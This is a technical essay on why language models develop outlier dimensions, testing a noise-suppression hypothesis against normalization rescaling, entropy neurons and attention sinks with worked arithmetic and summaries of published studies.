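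In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive false ones but also reduces the true reading to 0.69. The network can make up for this by lengthening all five direction vectors by 20 percent and using a bias of −0.45. The true reading is then 1 and the others are 0, but at half strength the true reading is only 0.28 instead of 0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes this as a trade-off, because the bias that removes false signals also shrinks real ones.

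Thresholds matter more when there are many features. In the earlier example, 100 of 50,000 features are active at strength 1. Without a bias, about half of the absent features get a positive reading. These false readings are small, but they add up to about 3,100, while the true readings add up to 100. A bias of −0.5 reduces the false total to about 1.4 and the true total to 50, so the false total falls from 31 times the true total to about 3 percent of it.

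This calculation assigns one neuron to each feature. Real MLP layers probably have fewer neurons than features, so researchers studying computation in superposition ask whether one neuron can serve several features. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of input features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, which are either 0 or 1, and has a bias of −1, so it stays off when only one feature in its subset is active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives approximately their AND. Other active features can also turn on a few of these neurons, but this is rare when few features are active at a time, so the average stays close to the correct value.

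Small errors can still grow exponentially when many such layers follow one another. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which outputs the same features with much less interference. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, keep each source of noise below a fixed bound so that the next ReLU removes it completely. In the analysis in *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a threshold unit works better when its bias is optimized instead of fixed halfway between the two cases it should separate. A constant coordinate would allow this optimization, since each neuron can weight it differently.

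These theories support the general idea that thresholds suppress interference, but they give no reason to expect outlier dimensions. Their biases are about as large as the signals, and no coordinate has to be dozens of times larger than the rest. The constant does not have to lie along one coordinate either. If every token's vector contains the same component $u$, spread over all 4,096 dimensions, then $w \cdot u$ is a bias just as $w_k c$ is. The average of the residual stream over many tokens is such a component, and a model is likely to have one whether or not any dimension is an outlier.

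A network can also deal with interference without negative biases. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no bias also makes every pairwise AND available to a linear readout, which cancels the false signals by averaging over many neurons. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) discusses another possibility, in which a feature that would cause a false signal also inhibits that signal through separate negative connections. Unlike a fixed threshold, this inhibition depends on which features are active.

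There is also little evidence about whether training finds such solutions. One toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this result to a flaw in the setup that mixed other inputs into the training targets, as they report in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Without the mixing, the model did no better than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task with two losses, in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Under squared error, it again handled only half of the functions. Under the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons. Whether a network computes in superposition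 can therefore depend on its loss function, and language models use neither of these two.

Hänni and colleagues cite one piece of evidence from real language models, which they call weak and which does not involve outlier dimensions. In GPT-2 small, slightly changing an activation vector often has almost no effect on the output, as one would expect if later layers correct small errors.

### Why a constant cannot respond to context

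In Dettmers's hypothesis, the model removes features that are irrelevant in context, but a constant coordinate sets the same threshold for every token. The river meaning of "bank" is irrelevant in a text about finance but matters in one about fishing. A fixed threshold would remove a weak signal for that meaning in both texts and keep a strong one in both. The ordinary coordinates or some other part of the model would have to carry information about which meaning to keep.

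In attention, a strictly constant coordinate can do even less. Dettmers names the attention softmax as one of the places where outliers take effect. That softmax compares tokens, however, while the one in his example compares the outputs for a single token. Write the query of token $i$ as $q_0 + q'_i$ and the key of token $j$ as $k_0 + k'_j$, where $q_0$ and $k_0$ come from the constant coordinate. The attention score is then

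$$(q_0 + q'_i) \cdot (k_0 + k'_j) = q_0 \cdot k_0 + q'_i \cdot k_0 + q_0 \cdot k'_j + q'_i \cdot k'_j.$$

The first two terms are the same for every token $j$ that token $i$ could attend to, and adding the same number to all its inputs does not change a softmax. The constant in the keys therefore has no effect. The constant in the queries leaves the term $q_0 \cdot k'_j$, a fixed preference for certain kinds of token, whichever token is attending. (Models that rotate queries and keys according to position, such as GPT-J, also get a term that depends on the distance between two tokens.)

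This helps to interpret the drop in the largest attention weight when Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero. They measured the drop separately for each layer, so errors from earlier layers did not accumulate. Apart from the effect of position, the drop must come either from the fixed preference in the queries or from differences in the outlier's value between tokens. It is not evidence that outliers remove weak attention scores using a threshold. A coordinate that is extreme on just one token can strongly change attention, but that is a separate case, known as massive activations.

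The values in a real outlier dimension vary. Dettmers gives the example values −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67 for one dimension. If a neuron's weight on this dimension produces an average threshold of 0.5, the threshold ranges from 0.22 to 0.72 across these values. In the example with 50,000 features, a threshold of 0.22 lets through about 4,200 false readings instead of 34. At 0.72, the neurons miss about 4 of the 100 features that are present.

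Such variation makes a threshold worse if it is random, but it would be useful if the coordinate were larger on tokens with more interference. The threshold would then rise with the noise, which an ordinary bias cannot do. This version of the hypothesis also fits the question Bagiński and colleagues asked, because the model would suppress noise more strongly in contexts with more of it. It predicts that the outlier's value follows the amount of interference from token to token, which neither Dettmers's post nor the hackathon paper tests.

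### Models that already have biases

A lack of bias terms cannot be the general explanation for outlier dimensions. If outlier dimensions exist to provide thresholds, models with ordinary biases should have little need for them. But GPT-2 and BERT both have outlier dimensions, along with learned biases in their attention and MLP layers and a learned shift in every LayerNorm. The LLaMA2 models have neither biases nor shifts, so their outlier dimensions could be a substitute.

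In a pre-norm model, a bias term should even filter noise better than a large constant coordinate does. The bias is added after normalization has divided the vector by its RMS, so a neuron with bias $b$ responds when $w \cdot x$ exceeds $|b|$ times the RMS. This threshold rises with the noise, because the RMS is close to the size of the interference. Normalization divides a constant coordinate $c$ in the residual stream along with everything else, so its threshold stays at $|w_k c|$.

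Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 when 100 features are active, and another text activates 200. The constant coordinate then lets through about 590 false readings and misses about 2 true ones. With the bias term, the threshold rises to 0.71. It then misses about 19 true readings but lets through only 34 false ones, so the bias term makes far fewer errors in total.

Neurons might still come to depend on a large constant coordinate, even though they have biases of their own, because a bias made from the coordinate can change faster during training. In plain gradient descent, the gradient for the weight $w_k$ is $c$ times the gradient for an ordinary bias, and the resulting change in $w_k$ is multiplied by $c$ again in the neuron's input. A bias made from the coordinate therefore changes $c^2$ times as fast as an ordinary one, or about 3,400 times as fast for $c = -58$. With Adam, the most common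 optimizer for language models, the factor would be closer to 58, because Adam makes steps of roughly equal size for all parameters. This argument assumes that the coordinate is already large, so it explains why a model would use an outlier dimension but not why the dimension grew.

### Sparser attention and less pruning

Dettmers supports his account with two observations. Above about 6.7 billion parameters, attention becomes very sparse, with a few tokens receiving almost all of it. MLP layers also tolerate less pruning (deleting weights from a trained model). According to Dettmers, one can delete about 95 percent of the weights in computer vision models and about 30 percent in language transformers without severe damage, but well below 5 percent once outliers have spread to all layers. He reasons that removing noise lets each group of neurons learn more features that are nearly independent,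 so fewer weights are superfluous.

Sparse attention is consistent with filtering, since a head that attends to fewer tokens takes in less irrelevant information. But much of the concentrated attention in language models goes to attention sinks, and a head that attends mainly to the first token may add almost nothing to the residual stream. Sparse attention would support Dettmers's account only if it concentrated on tokens that are useful for the prediction, and he does not report which tokens receive it. In a reply to a reader of his post, he says the sparsity reaches 99 percent but is only 40 percent for some inputs.

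The pruning result could have a simpler cause. Common pruning methods delete the smallest weights first, but a small weight can have a large effect on an outlier dimension. A weight of 0.01 on a coordinate of −60 contributes −0.6, as much as a weight of −0.6 on a coordinate of 1. If neurons get their thresholds from an outlier dimension through very small weights, pruning will delete many of those weights early and disable the thresholds. The model would then be fragile because of a few weights in each neuron, even if most of its other weights were superfluous. This explanation is consistent with outliers providing biases, but if it is right, the pruning result doesn't support the claim that MLP layers have become denser with features. Dettmers does not describe the pruning method, so we can't tell from the post which explanation is right. Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in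 how fully they use their weights, regardless of outliers.

### What any version of the hypothesis must show

For outlier dimensions to exist because they suppress noise, three things have to be true. They must reduce the effect of interference, this reduction must lower the model's loss, and it must be the reason training produces them.

In principle, one could measure the effect on interference by comparing how accurately a layer can read its features with and without the outlier dimension. The zeroing experiments do not show this effect, because removing a bias unrelated to interference would also raise perplexity.

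There is better evidence that less interference would lower the loss. Liu and colleagues found that the loss of open language models falls roughly in proportion to $1/d$ as the residual stream's width $d$ grows, and the average squared overlap between random directions falls the same way. Their fitted exponent is 0.91 ± 0.04, where exact proportionality would give 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this match does not establish what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. Even if interference is the cause, the benefit from outlier dimensions could be very small, as the similar accuracy of Ahmadian and colleagues' models suggests.

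The causal claim about training is the hardest to establish, because a model can use a large coordinate that arose for some other reason. *Understanding and Minimising* (2024) treats outliers as a product of training dynamics that depends on choices such as architecture and optimizer, and looks for ways to prevent them. If changing the optimizer removes the outliers while the features and their interference stay the same, the need to suppress noise is not enough by itself to produce them. A model can also come to depend on an outlier dimension that already exists, as BERT-base did when Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned it.

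## How a large coordinate shrinks all the others through normalization

A large coordinate can affect a layer even if the layer gives it zero weight. Normalization divides every coordinate by the size of the whole vector, so when one coordinate grows, all the others come out smaller. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling. The abstract of Qiu's conference talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, likewise describes outliers as factors that rescale the other coordinates and have little meaning of their own.

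### The arithmetic

Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates. Let 4,095 of them have a typical size (RMS) of 1, and let the last one have the value $c$. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{4095 + c^2}{4096}} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{c^2}{4096}}.$$

| Outlier $c$ | RMSNorm divides by | Ordinary coordinate afterwards | Outlier afterwards | Outlier's share of the squared length |
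|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 9% |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45 | 50% |
| 640 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 64 | 99% |

The effect becomes strong when the outlier is about $\sqrt{d}$ (here 64) times as large as an ordinary coordinate, because it then contributes as much squared length as all the other coordinates together. Only the square matters, so the outlier's sign makes no difference. The squares of several outliers add up, so six outliers of 40 have the same effect as one of 98 and shrink the rest to 0.55.

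A coordinate 20 times larger than the others, as reported in *LLM.int8()*, would shrink them by only 5 percent. However, *LLM.int8()* measured values after normalization and gain, so the same dimension may have been larger relative to the others in the residual stream. Massive activations shrink the other coordinates far more, but only on their own token. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,622 makes the normalization divisor at least 41, which reduces a median coordinate of 0.2 to 0.005.

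### The Qwen team's bound and the tiny gain

Qiu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the normalized vector. Let $h$ be the vector before normalization and $k$ the outlier dimension. The bound uses three quantities:

- $r = |h_k| / \lVert h \rVert$ is the outlier's size relative to the length of the whole vector.
- $\lVert \lambda \rVert_\infty$ is the largest gain in magnitude, where $\lambda$ is the vector of gains (written $\gamma$ in the formulas for RMSNorm and LayerNorm above).
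- $\varepsilon$ limits the outlier's own gain, so that $|\lambda_k| \le \varepsilon \lVert \lambda \rVert_\infty$. It has nothing to do with the tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero.

With a single outlier dimension,

$$\text{RMS}\big(\text{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le \lVert \lambda \rVert_\infty \sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}.$$

To derive this, divide $h$ by its length to get a vector $u$ whose squared entries add up to 1. The squared RMS of the output is then

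$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 u_i^2 = \lambda_k^2 r^2 + \sum_{i \ne k} \lambda_i^2 u_i^2.$$

The first term on the right is at most $\varepsilon^2 \lVert \lambda \rVert_\infty^2 r^2$. The second is at most $\lVert \lambda \rVert_\infty^2 (1 - r^2)$, because the remaining squared entries of $u$ add up to $1 - r^2$. Adding the two limits and taking the square root gives the bound. (The published proof divides by the RMS at a step where it needs the length, but the result is correct.)

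The bound falls only if the gain on the outlier is tiny. If that gain is as large as the others, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the square root equals 1 for every $r$. The normalized vector then keeps the same length, with the outlier making up more of it. With $c = 640$, the next matrix would receive 64 from the outlier and about 0.1 from each ordinary coordinate, so even with a small weight, the outlier would contribute far more to the output than everything else. A gain of 0.004 reduces the 64 to about 0.25. The square root is then 0.10, almost exactly the factor by which the ordinary coordinates shrink.

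The value of 0.004 comes from the Qwen team's model described earlier. Qiu and colleagues also give 0.006 as an example, compared with about 1 for most other dimensions. The bound limits the length of the output, but it does not show how large $r$ is in practice or explain what the model gains from a shorter vector.

The tiny gain also helps distinguish rescaling from the threshold mechanism, because an outlier can supply a threshold only if it reaches the neurons. Where the gain is 0.004 in the Qwen team's model, the outlier is at most 0.18 after the gain is applied, and a neuron would need a weight of about −2.8 to turn that into a bias of −0.5. Rescaling is the more plausible function there. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues studied, the layers received a median of −58 after the gain, which is more than enough for a threshold. Outlier dimensions may therefore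 work differently in different models.

### Why shrinking alone removes no noise

The main objection to the idea that rescaling suppresses noise is that it shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor. In the earlier example, with 100 of 50,000 features active, an active feature reads about 6.4 after normalization and the typical false reading is about 1. An outlier 640 times as large as an ordinary coordinate reduces these to 0.64 and 0.10, which leaves their ratio at 6.4.

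Shrinking can change the balance only if something later in the layer responds differently to small and large inputs. ReLU without a bias does not, because $\text{ReLU}(sx) = s\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for every positive $s$. ReLU with a bias does, because the bias stays the same size while the readings shrink, so a reading must be larger in the original stream to outweigh it.

Other activation functions respond to scale even without a bias. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged and large negative inputs almost vanish. Near zero, GELU($x$) is close to $x/2$, so it halves positive and negative inputs alike and filters very little. Many recent models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the same input:

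$$W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{up}}x) \odot \text{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big), \qquad \text{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Because both factors shrink, the output falls roughly with the square of the scale.

The table below applies these functions to the example. A "typical" false output is the RMS over absent features, and the SwiGLU row assumes both matrices read the same feature.

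| | No outlier | Outlier 64 times an ordinary coordinate | Outlier 640 times an ordinary coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of an active feature | 6.4 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Typical false reading | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| ReLU: true output relative to typical false output | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| ReLU with bias −3.2: false readings that pass | 34 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ReLU with bias −3.2: active features missed, of 100 | 0.07 | 3 | 100 |
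| GELU: true output relative to typical false output | 9.8 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| SwiGLU: output for an active feature | 41 | 20 | 0.27 |

Only the threshold produces a large change. With the smaller outlier, false readings almost disappear, but the neurons miss three features. With the larger one, they miss every feature. Moderate shrinking helps GELU a little, and its ratio peaks at about 11.6 when the factor is near 0.3. As inputs approach zero, the ratio falls back to 6.4 and GELU no longer filters at all. SwiGLU increases the contrast between strong and weak readings at any scale, so shrinking mostly makes its output smaller.

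In attention, shrinking works against filtering. The score between two tokens is the product of a query and a key, so it shrinks by the product of the two tokens' shrink factors. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 5, which gives them 99.3 and 0.7 percent of the attention. If all the tokens shrink to a tenth, the difference becomes 0.05 and the split is about 51 to 49. The head then averages over tokens it would otherwise give almost no weight. Training could compensate with larger query and key weights, but rescaling by itself cannot explain the sparse attention that Dettmers reports. In models that also normalize queries and keys separately, the attention weights no longer depend on the scale of the input, and only the values shrink.

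Strongly shrinking a layer's input can also make its whole output small. The residual stream keeps its original size, so adding this output leaves the token's representation almost unchanged. The layer then contributes little noise, but also little useful information. This would help on tokens where the layer's output is mostly wrong. However, an outlier in the residual stream affects every later layer until some layer removes it, so it is poorly suited to suppressing just one layer.

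### What a constant outlier can and cannot do

If the outlier makes up the same share of the vector on every token, it always shrinks the other coordinates by the same factor, $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. The model's ordinary parameters could do this without an outlier. Multiplying the other coordinates' gains by this factor would give exactly the same result, and a larger bias can replace the effect of constant shrinking on thresholds.

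When an outlier has a fixed value and is large enough to dominate the norm, RMSNorm divides by nearly the same number on every token, even if the other coordinates vary in size. This preserves information about the strength of the other coordinates, which normalization would otherwise remove. It also weakens the automatic rise in thresholds that makes an ordinary bias useful against interference. When the number of active features in the example rises from 100 to 200, the divisor normally rises by 41 percent. With an outlier that starts at 64 times the size of an ordinary coordinate and keeps its value, the divisor rises by only 22 percent. With one that starts at 640 times, it rises by 0.5 percent.

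Rescaling suppresses interference beyond what normalization already does only if the outlier is larger, relative to the rest of the vector, on tokens with more interference. Outlier values do vary, and Dettmers gives examples from −20 to −67. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions with ordinary coordinates of about 1, outliers of those sizes would scale the other coordinates by factors from 0.95 to 0.69. That much variation could matter, but only if it tracks the amount of interference.

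Qiu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that outlier dimensions respond to interference. They observe that these dimensions are not tied to specific inputs and conclude that they carry no information about the data. They were also able to move much of an outlier's size into a learned multiplier applied before RMSNorm. These findings do not rule out a response to interference, since a dimension can be large on every token and still vary usefully in size. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why a model needs rescaling, so their account is not a version of the noise-suppression hypothesis.

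### An image generator with the same mechanism

The best-known precedent comes from StyleGAN, a network that generates images. Its layers hold feature maps, which are grids with one number for each position in the image. StyleGAN normalizes each map separately by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) investigated blobs in its images that look like water droplets. Even when the final image showed no obvious blob, the maps inside the network contained one. The blob appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64 and grew stronger at higher resolutions.

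A map of 64 by 64 has 4,096 positions, so the arithmetic is nearly the same as for a vector with 4,096 coordinates. A spike at one position raises the standard deviation, so normalization shrinks the values everywhere else. Karras and colleagues propose that the generator uses the spike to control signal strength in the rest of the map. Normalizing each map separately would otherwise destroy information about how strong the maps are relative to one another. The persistence of such blobs is surprising because a second network learns during training to tell generated images from real ones and should penalize them.

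Two observations support this explanation. The droplets disappeared when the team removed the normalization. They also disappeared when the team scaled the weights by the signal's expected size instead of measuring each map, and this change barely affected a standard measure of image quality (4.40 before, 4.39 after; lower is better). The droplet was missing from perhaps 0.1 percent of the original network's images, and those images were severely corrupted, which shows that the generator had come to depend on it.

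Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, suggest that the droplets arise by accident, when noise starts a small bright region and normalization amplifies it. StyleGAN adds random noise at every layer to vary fine details. When they changed only this noise, the face stayed almost the same but the droplet moved. In their calculation, if a fraction $\alpha$ of the positions holds nearly all of the signal, normalization brings those positions to about $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. This value is larger for smaller regions, and is about 32 for a region covering a thousandth of the map.

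Karras and colleagues' own experiments weaken the first half of this explanation. For another test, they trained a generator without noise inputs, and the droplets still appeared in its images. So noise can determine where a droplet forms, but it isn't necessary for one to form. The amplification argument is more persuasive, and it could explain how a spike starts before it is useful to the network. Neither explanation involves suppressing interference. The case shows that a trained network can depend on a large value that changes the scale of everything else, but their account of that value's role is closer to preserving information than to removing noise.

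### Neurons that regulate confidence

In language models, the best evidence for useful rescaling comes from the final normalization, just before the output matrix produces the scores for the next token. The scale of these scores determines how confident the prediction is after the softmax, but doesn't affect the order of the candidates. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 3, the probabilities are 95 and 5 percent. Multiplying the scores by 0.71 changes the probabilities to 89 and 11 percent, and multiplying them by 0.1 changes the probabilities to 57 and 43 percent.

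*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons in the last MLP layer that seem to work this way. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the relative scores. In GPT-2 small, they write almost entirely to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, which the output matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output makes the vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink. Like the tiny gain on an outlier dimension, these directions let a component lengthen the vector while adding little else.

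The team tested this by freezing the scale. Let $x$ be the final residual stream and $x'$ the same vector after setting one neuron to its average activation. They measured how much this changes the loss $L$ in two ways:

$$\text{Total} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(\text{LN}(x)) - L(\text{LN}(x'))\big|, \qquad \text{Direct} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(\text{LN}(x)) - L(\text{LN}_{x}(x'))\big|.$$

In the second formula, $\text{LN}_x$ divides by the standard deviation of the original $x$, so the neuron can no longer act by changing the scale. The quantity $1 - \text{Direct}/\text{Total}$ estimates how much of the neuron's effect passes through normalization. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects barely differed for 100 random neurons. They differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues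 found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B.

These neurons also respond to context, which a constant outlier cannot do. One neuron in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is confident and right, but prevents large losses when it is confident and wrong. The team also gave the model a sequence of 100 random tokens twice in a row. During the repetition, the model's predictions became very confident and this neuron became more active. When the team capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) fell by up to 70 percent.

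This case answers the objection about signal and noise, but only at the output softmax. If interference makes the final scores unreliable, shrinking them all can lower the loss even though their ratios stay the same, because a less confident prediction has a lower loss when it is wrong. This does not explain why a model would have outlier dimensions in its middle layers. Stolfo and colleagues describe these neurons as a hedge against confident mistakes, and they did not identify the ignored directions with outlier dimensions.

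### GPT-2 with a constant scale

If it matters that normalization rescales each token by a different amount, a model should perform worse when normalization divides every token's vector by the same number. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on all four sizes of GPT-2 (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). One LayerNorm at a time, they replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, and they continued training after each replacement so that the model could adapt. They also added a penalty that pushed the vectors of different tokens toward the same size.

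Removing LayerNorm raised the loss only slightly on held-out web text. GPT-2 XL reached 2.505 without it, compared with 2.480 for a control that received the same additional training but kept LayerNorm. For the other model sizes, the difference on this text was between 0.01 and 0.07. More training did not close the gap. On a broader collection of text, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm rose to 130 because of a very small number of sequences, on which the model apparently made extremely confident errors. When the team removed sequences containing tokens that never occurred in the web text, the difference was again about 0.03.

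Entropy neurons stopped working in the models with a constant scale, as Stolfo and colleagues' explanation predicts. In GPT-2 medium, setting each of the three strongest to its average activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the changed one. The changed model was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original.

In these models, no outlier can rescale the other coordinates. Finished GPT-2 models can therefore do almost as well without any token-by-token rescaling, including any that suppresses noise. This is strong evidence, at least up to 1.5 billion parameters, against rescaling having a large benefit that nothing else can provide. It is weaker evidence about what the original models do, since the additional training may have moved the same function to another part of the model. Rescaling may also matter more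 while a model is learning. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model without normalization from the start, the loss was much higher.

Baroni and colleagues found that rescaling has a large effect on the calculations inside the original GPT-2 small. They removed the output of single attention heads and compared the true change in the scores with an estimate that froze the final scale. On average, the estimate was off by 49 percent of the true effect's size. Experiments that remove an outlier dimension face the same problem, because the removal also enlarges every other coordinate after normalization. Freezing the scale would separate the loss of the dimension's direct contribution from the effect of that enlargement.

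### Outgrowing old features and correcting them

Transformers also have two ways to shrink unwanted features relative to others, and neither needs an outlier dimension. One is the growth of the residual stream, whose length in GPT-2 XL increases by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41. By layer 41, a feature that entered at layer 5 and kept its size is about a fifth as large after normalization, while newly written features start at full strength.

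Every layer receives a normalized input, so later layers have to write larger outputs to produce this growth. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights do increase with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. A likely advantage of growth is that it can shrink a feature relative to the rest of the stream without precise information about that feature. To delete a feature, a layer has to write exactly its negative, but normalization hides how large the feature is in the stream. Growth also shrinks old features that are still useful, unless a layer writes them again. In some models, the stream's norm falls over part of the depth.

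Layers in many models partly cancel what earlier layers added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighboring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs, whereas the cosine similarity of two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would rarely fall outside ±0.03. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

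To test whether the second layer responds to the first, researchers changed the strength of the first layer's output before passing it on. As they increased it, the second layer counteracted it more, in a nearly linear relationship. The response differed among the strongest directions in the first layer's output. For some it was close to −1, meaning that the second layer completely cancels a small change in that direction. For others it was about +0.5, and the second layer amplified them.

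Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more information from the context, removes the wrong ones. For the last part of the number "1,808,202", a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this interpretation. If it is right, it closely matches the removal of irrelevant features that Dettmers describes, but the models do it by subtracting particular directions rather than by shrinking the whole vector, which could not remove "thousand" and keep "million".

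An outlier dimension could still make such corrections easier. A large coordinate with a stable value keeps the divisor nearly the same from token to token, so a layer can estimate a feature's original size more accurately and add a negative vector of the right length to cancel it. The outlier would then help remove noise by keeping the scale steady rather than by changing it with the amount of noise.

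## Other functions: letting attention do nothing, and predicting frequent words

Large coordinates may also have functions unrelated to superposition. One proposal is that they let an attention head add nothing to the residual stream when an update wouldn't be useful. Another is that they raise the probability of frequent words in next-token prediction.

### Why an attention head needs a sink

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it must always attend to something. For example, a head that copies information about a sentence's subject to its verb has nothing useful to add at tokens that aren't verbs, but it still has to attend to something there. Its output at those tokens is close to zero only if most of its attention weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

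Such a token works as a gate. Suppose the current token's query gives the ordinary tokens scores $s_j$ and the sink a score $s_0$, and the sink's value vector is exactly zero. If $v_j$ are the values of the ordinary tokens, the head's output is

$$\sum_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}\,v_j \;=\; g \sum_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}\,v_j, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_0-\log\sum_k e^{s_k}}}.$$

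The sum on the right is the average that the head would compute without the sink. The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and it can differ for every token because all the scores depend on that token's query. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly interprets the outliers as scaling factors that depend on context, according to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025).

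To do nothing, an attention head must give the sink token a much higher score than the other tokens. If 4,095 other tokens all have a score of 0, the sink needs a score of about 13 to receive 99 percent of the attention, and no finite score gives it all of the attention. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argue in *Quantizable Transformers* that this need for high scores causes outliers. In their account, normalization limits the size of the vectors that enter an attention layer, so an earlier MLP has to write a very large value to make the scores differ enough. Because the softmax never reaches exactly zero, training keeps pushing the scores apart and the outliers keep growing.

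They based this on BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the MLP outputs of layers 10 and 11, they counted values more than six standard deviations from the mean as outliers. More than 97 percent of these outliers occurred at separator tokens, periods and commas. One head they examined gave almost all of its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small. In a vision transformer, the outliers occurred at uninformative patches, often in the background, which also received most of the attention in the next layer.

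The choice of that head in BERT was questionable. The dimension with the most outliers was number 180, which Bondarenko and colleagues assigned to the third head because it falls in the third group of 64 dimensions. But each head reads from all 768 dimensions of the stream, so no dimension belongs to a single head. Their retraining experiments are much better evidence.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

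Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how a massive activation produces a sink in Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B it starts in an early MLP, which uses SwiGLU and therefore multiplies two readings of its input. On the tokens in question, the swish function barely changes the reading it receives, so each output coordinate is approximately a quadratic function of the input. For the coordinates that become massive, one direction $u$ dominates this function:

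$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(u\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, with length $\sqrt d$, and $\theta$ is its angle to $u$. For an input in a random direction, $d\cos^2\theta$ averages 1. For one that points exactly along $u$, it is 4,096. This explains why the effect is so large on a few tokens and negligible on the rest. The massive coordinates also share nearly the same $u$, so they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

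The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1. The attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector toward $u$. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens produce a massive activation when they come first, though they rarely do so elsewhere. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, with a similar result. Shi and colleagues found that the gain before the decisive MLP also helps in Qwen3-4B, because the first token's vector is concentrated in dimensions with large gains.

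In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations on one token average 2,557 and −1,507. Before applying its gain, RMSNorm scales them to about 55 and −32 and shrinks the other coordinates almost to zero. The layer therefore receives a vector with essentially two nonzero coordinates.

After normalization, a second token with massive activations has nearly the same vector as the first, even if its values are much smaller. In the example from Sun and colleagues' 2024 paper on massive activations, the four values had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to another, the ratios within the pairs are 1.69 and 1.68, and normalization removes the difference in scale. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that such tokens have very similar vectors once the massive activations appear, with cosine similarities close to 1, although their vectors differ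 before that.

A vector with two nonzero coordinates produces a key that combines only two columns of the key matrix, in nearly the same proportions in every text, so heads can learn queries that match it. Each token's query determines how well it matches this key, so a constant value can control a head differently on each token. A coordinate with the same value on every token cannot have this effect, because its contribution to the keys cancels in the softmax.

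The sink's value vector is nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the parts from the sink tokens and from all other tokens. The sink part was almost identical for every token, so they describe it as a bias added to the head's output. The head does almost nothing if this bias is small, and otherwise adds a fixed vector that later layers can allow for.

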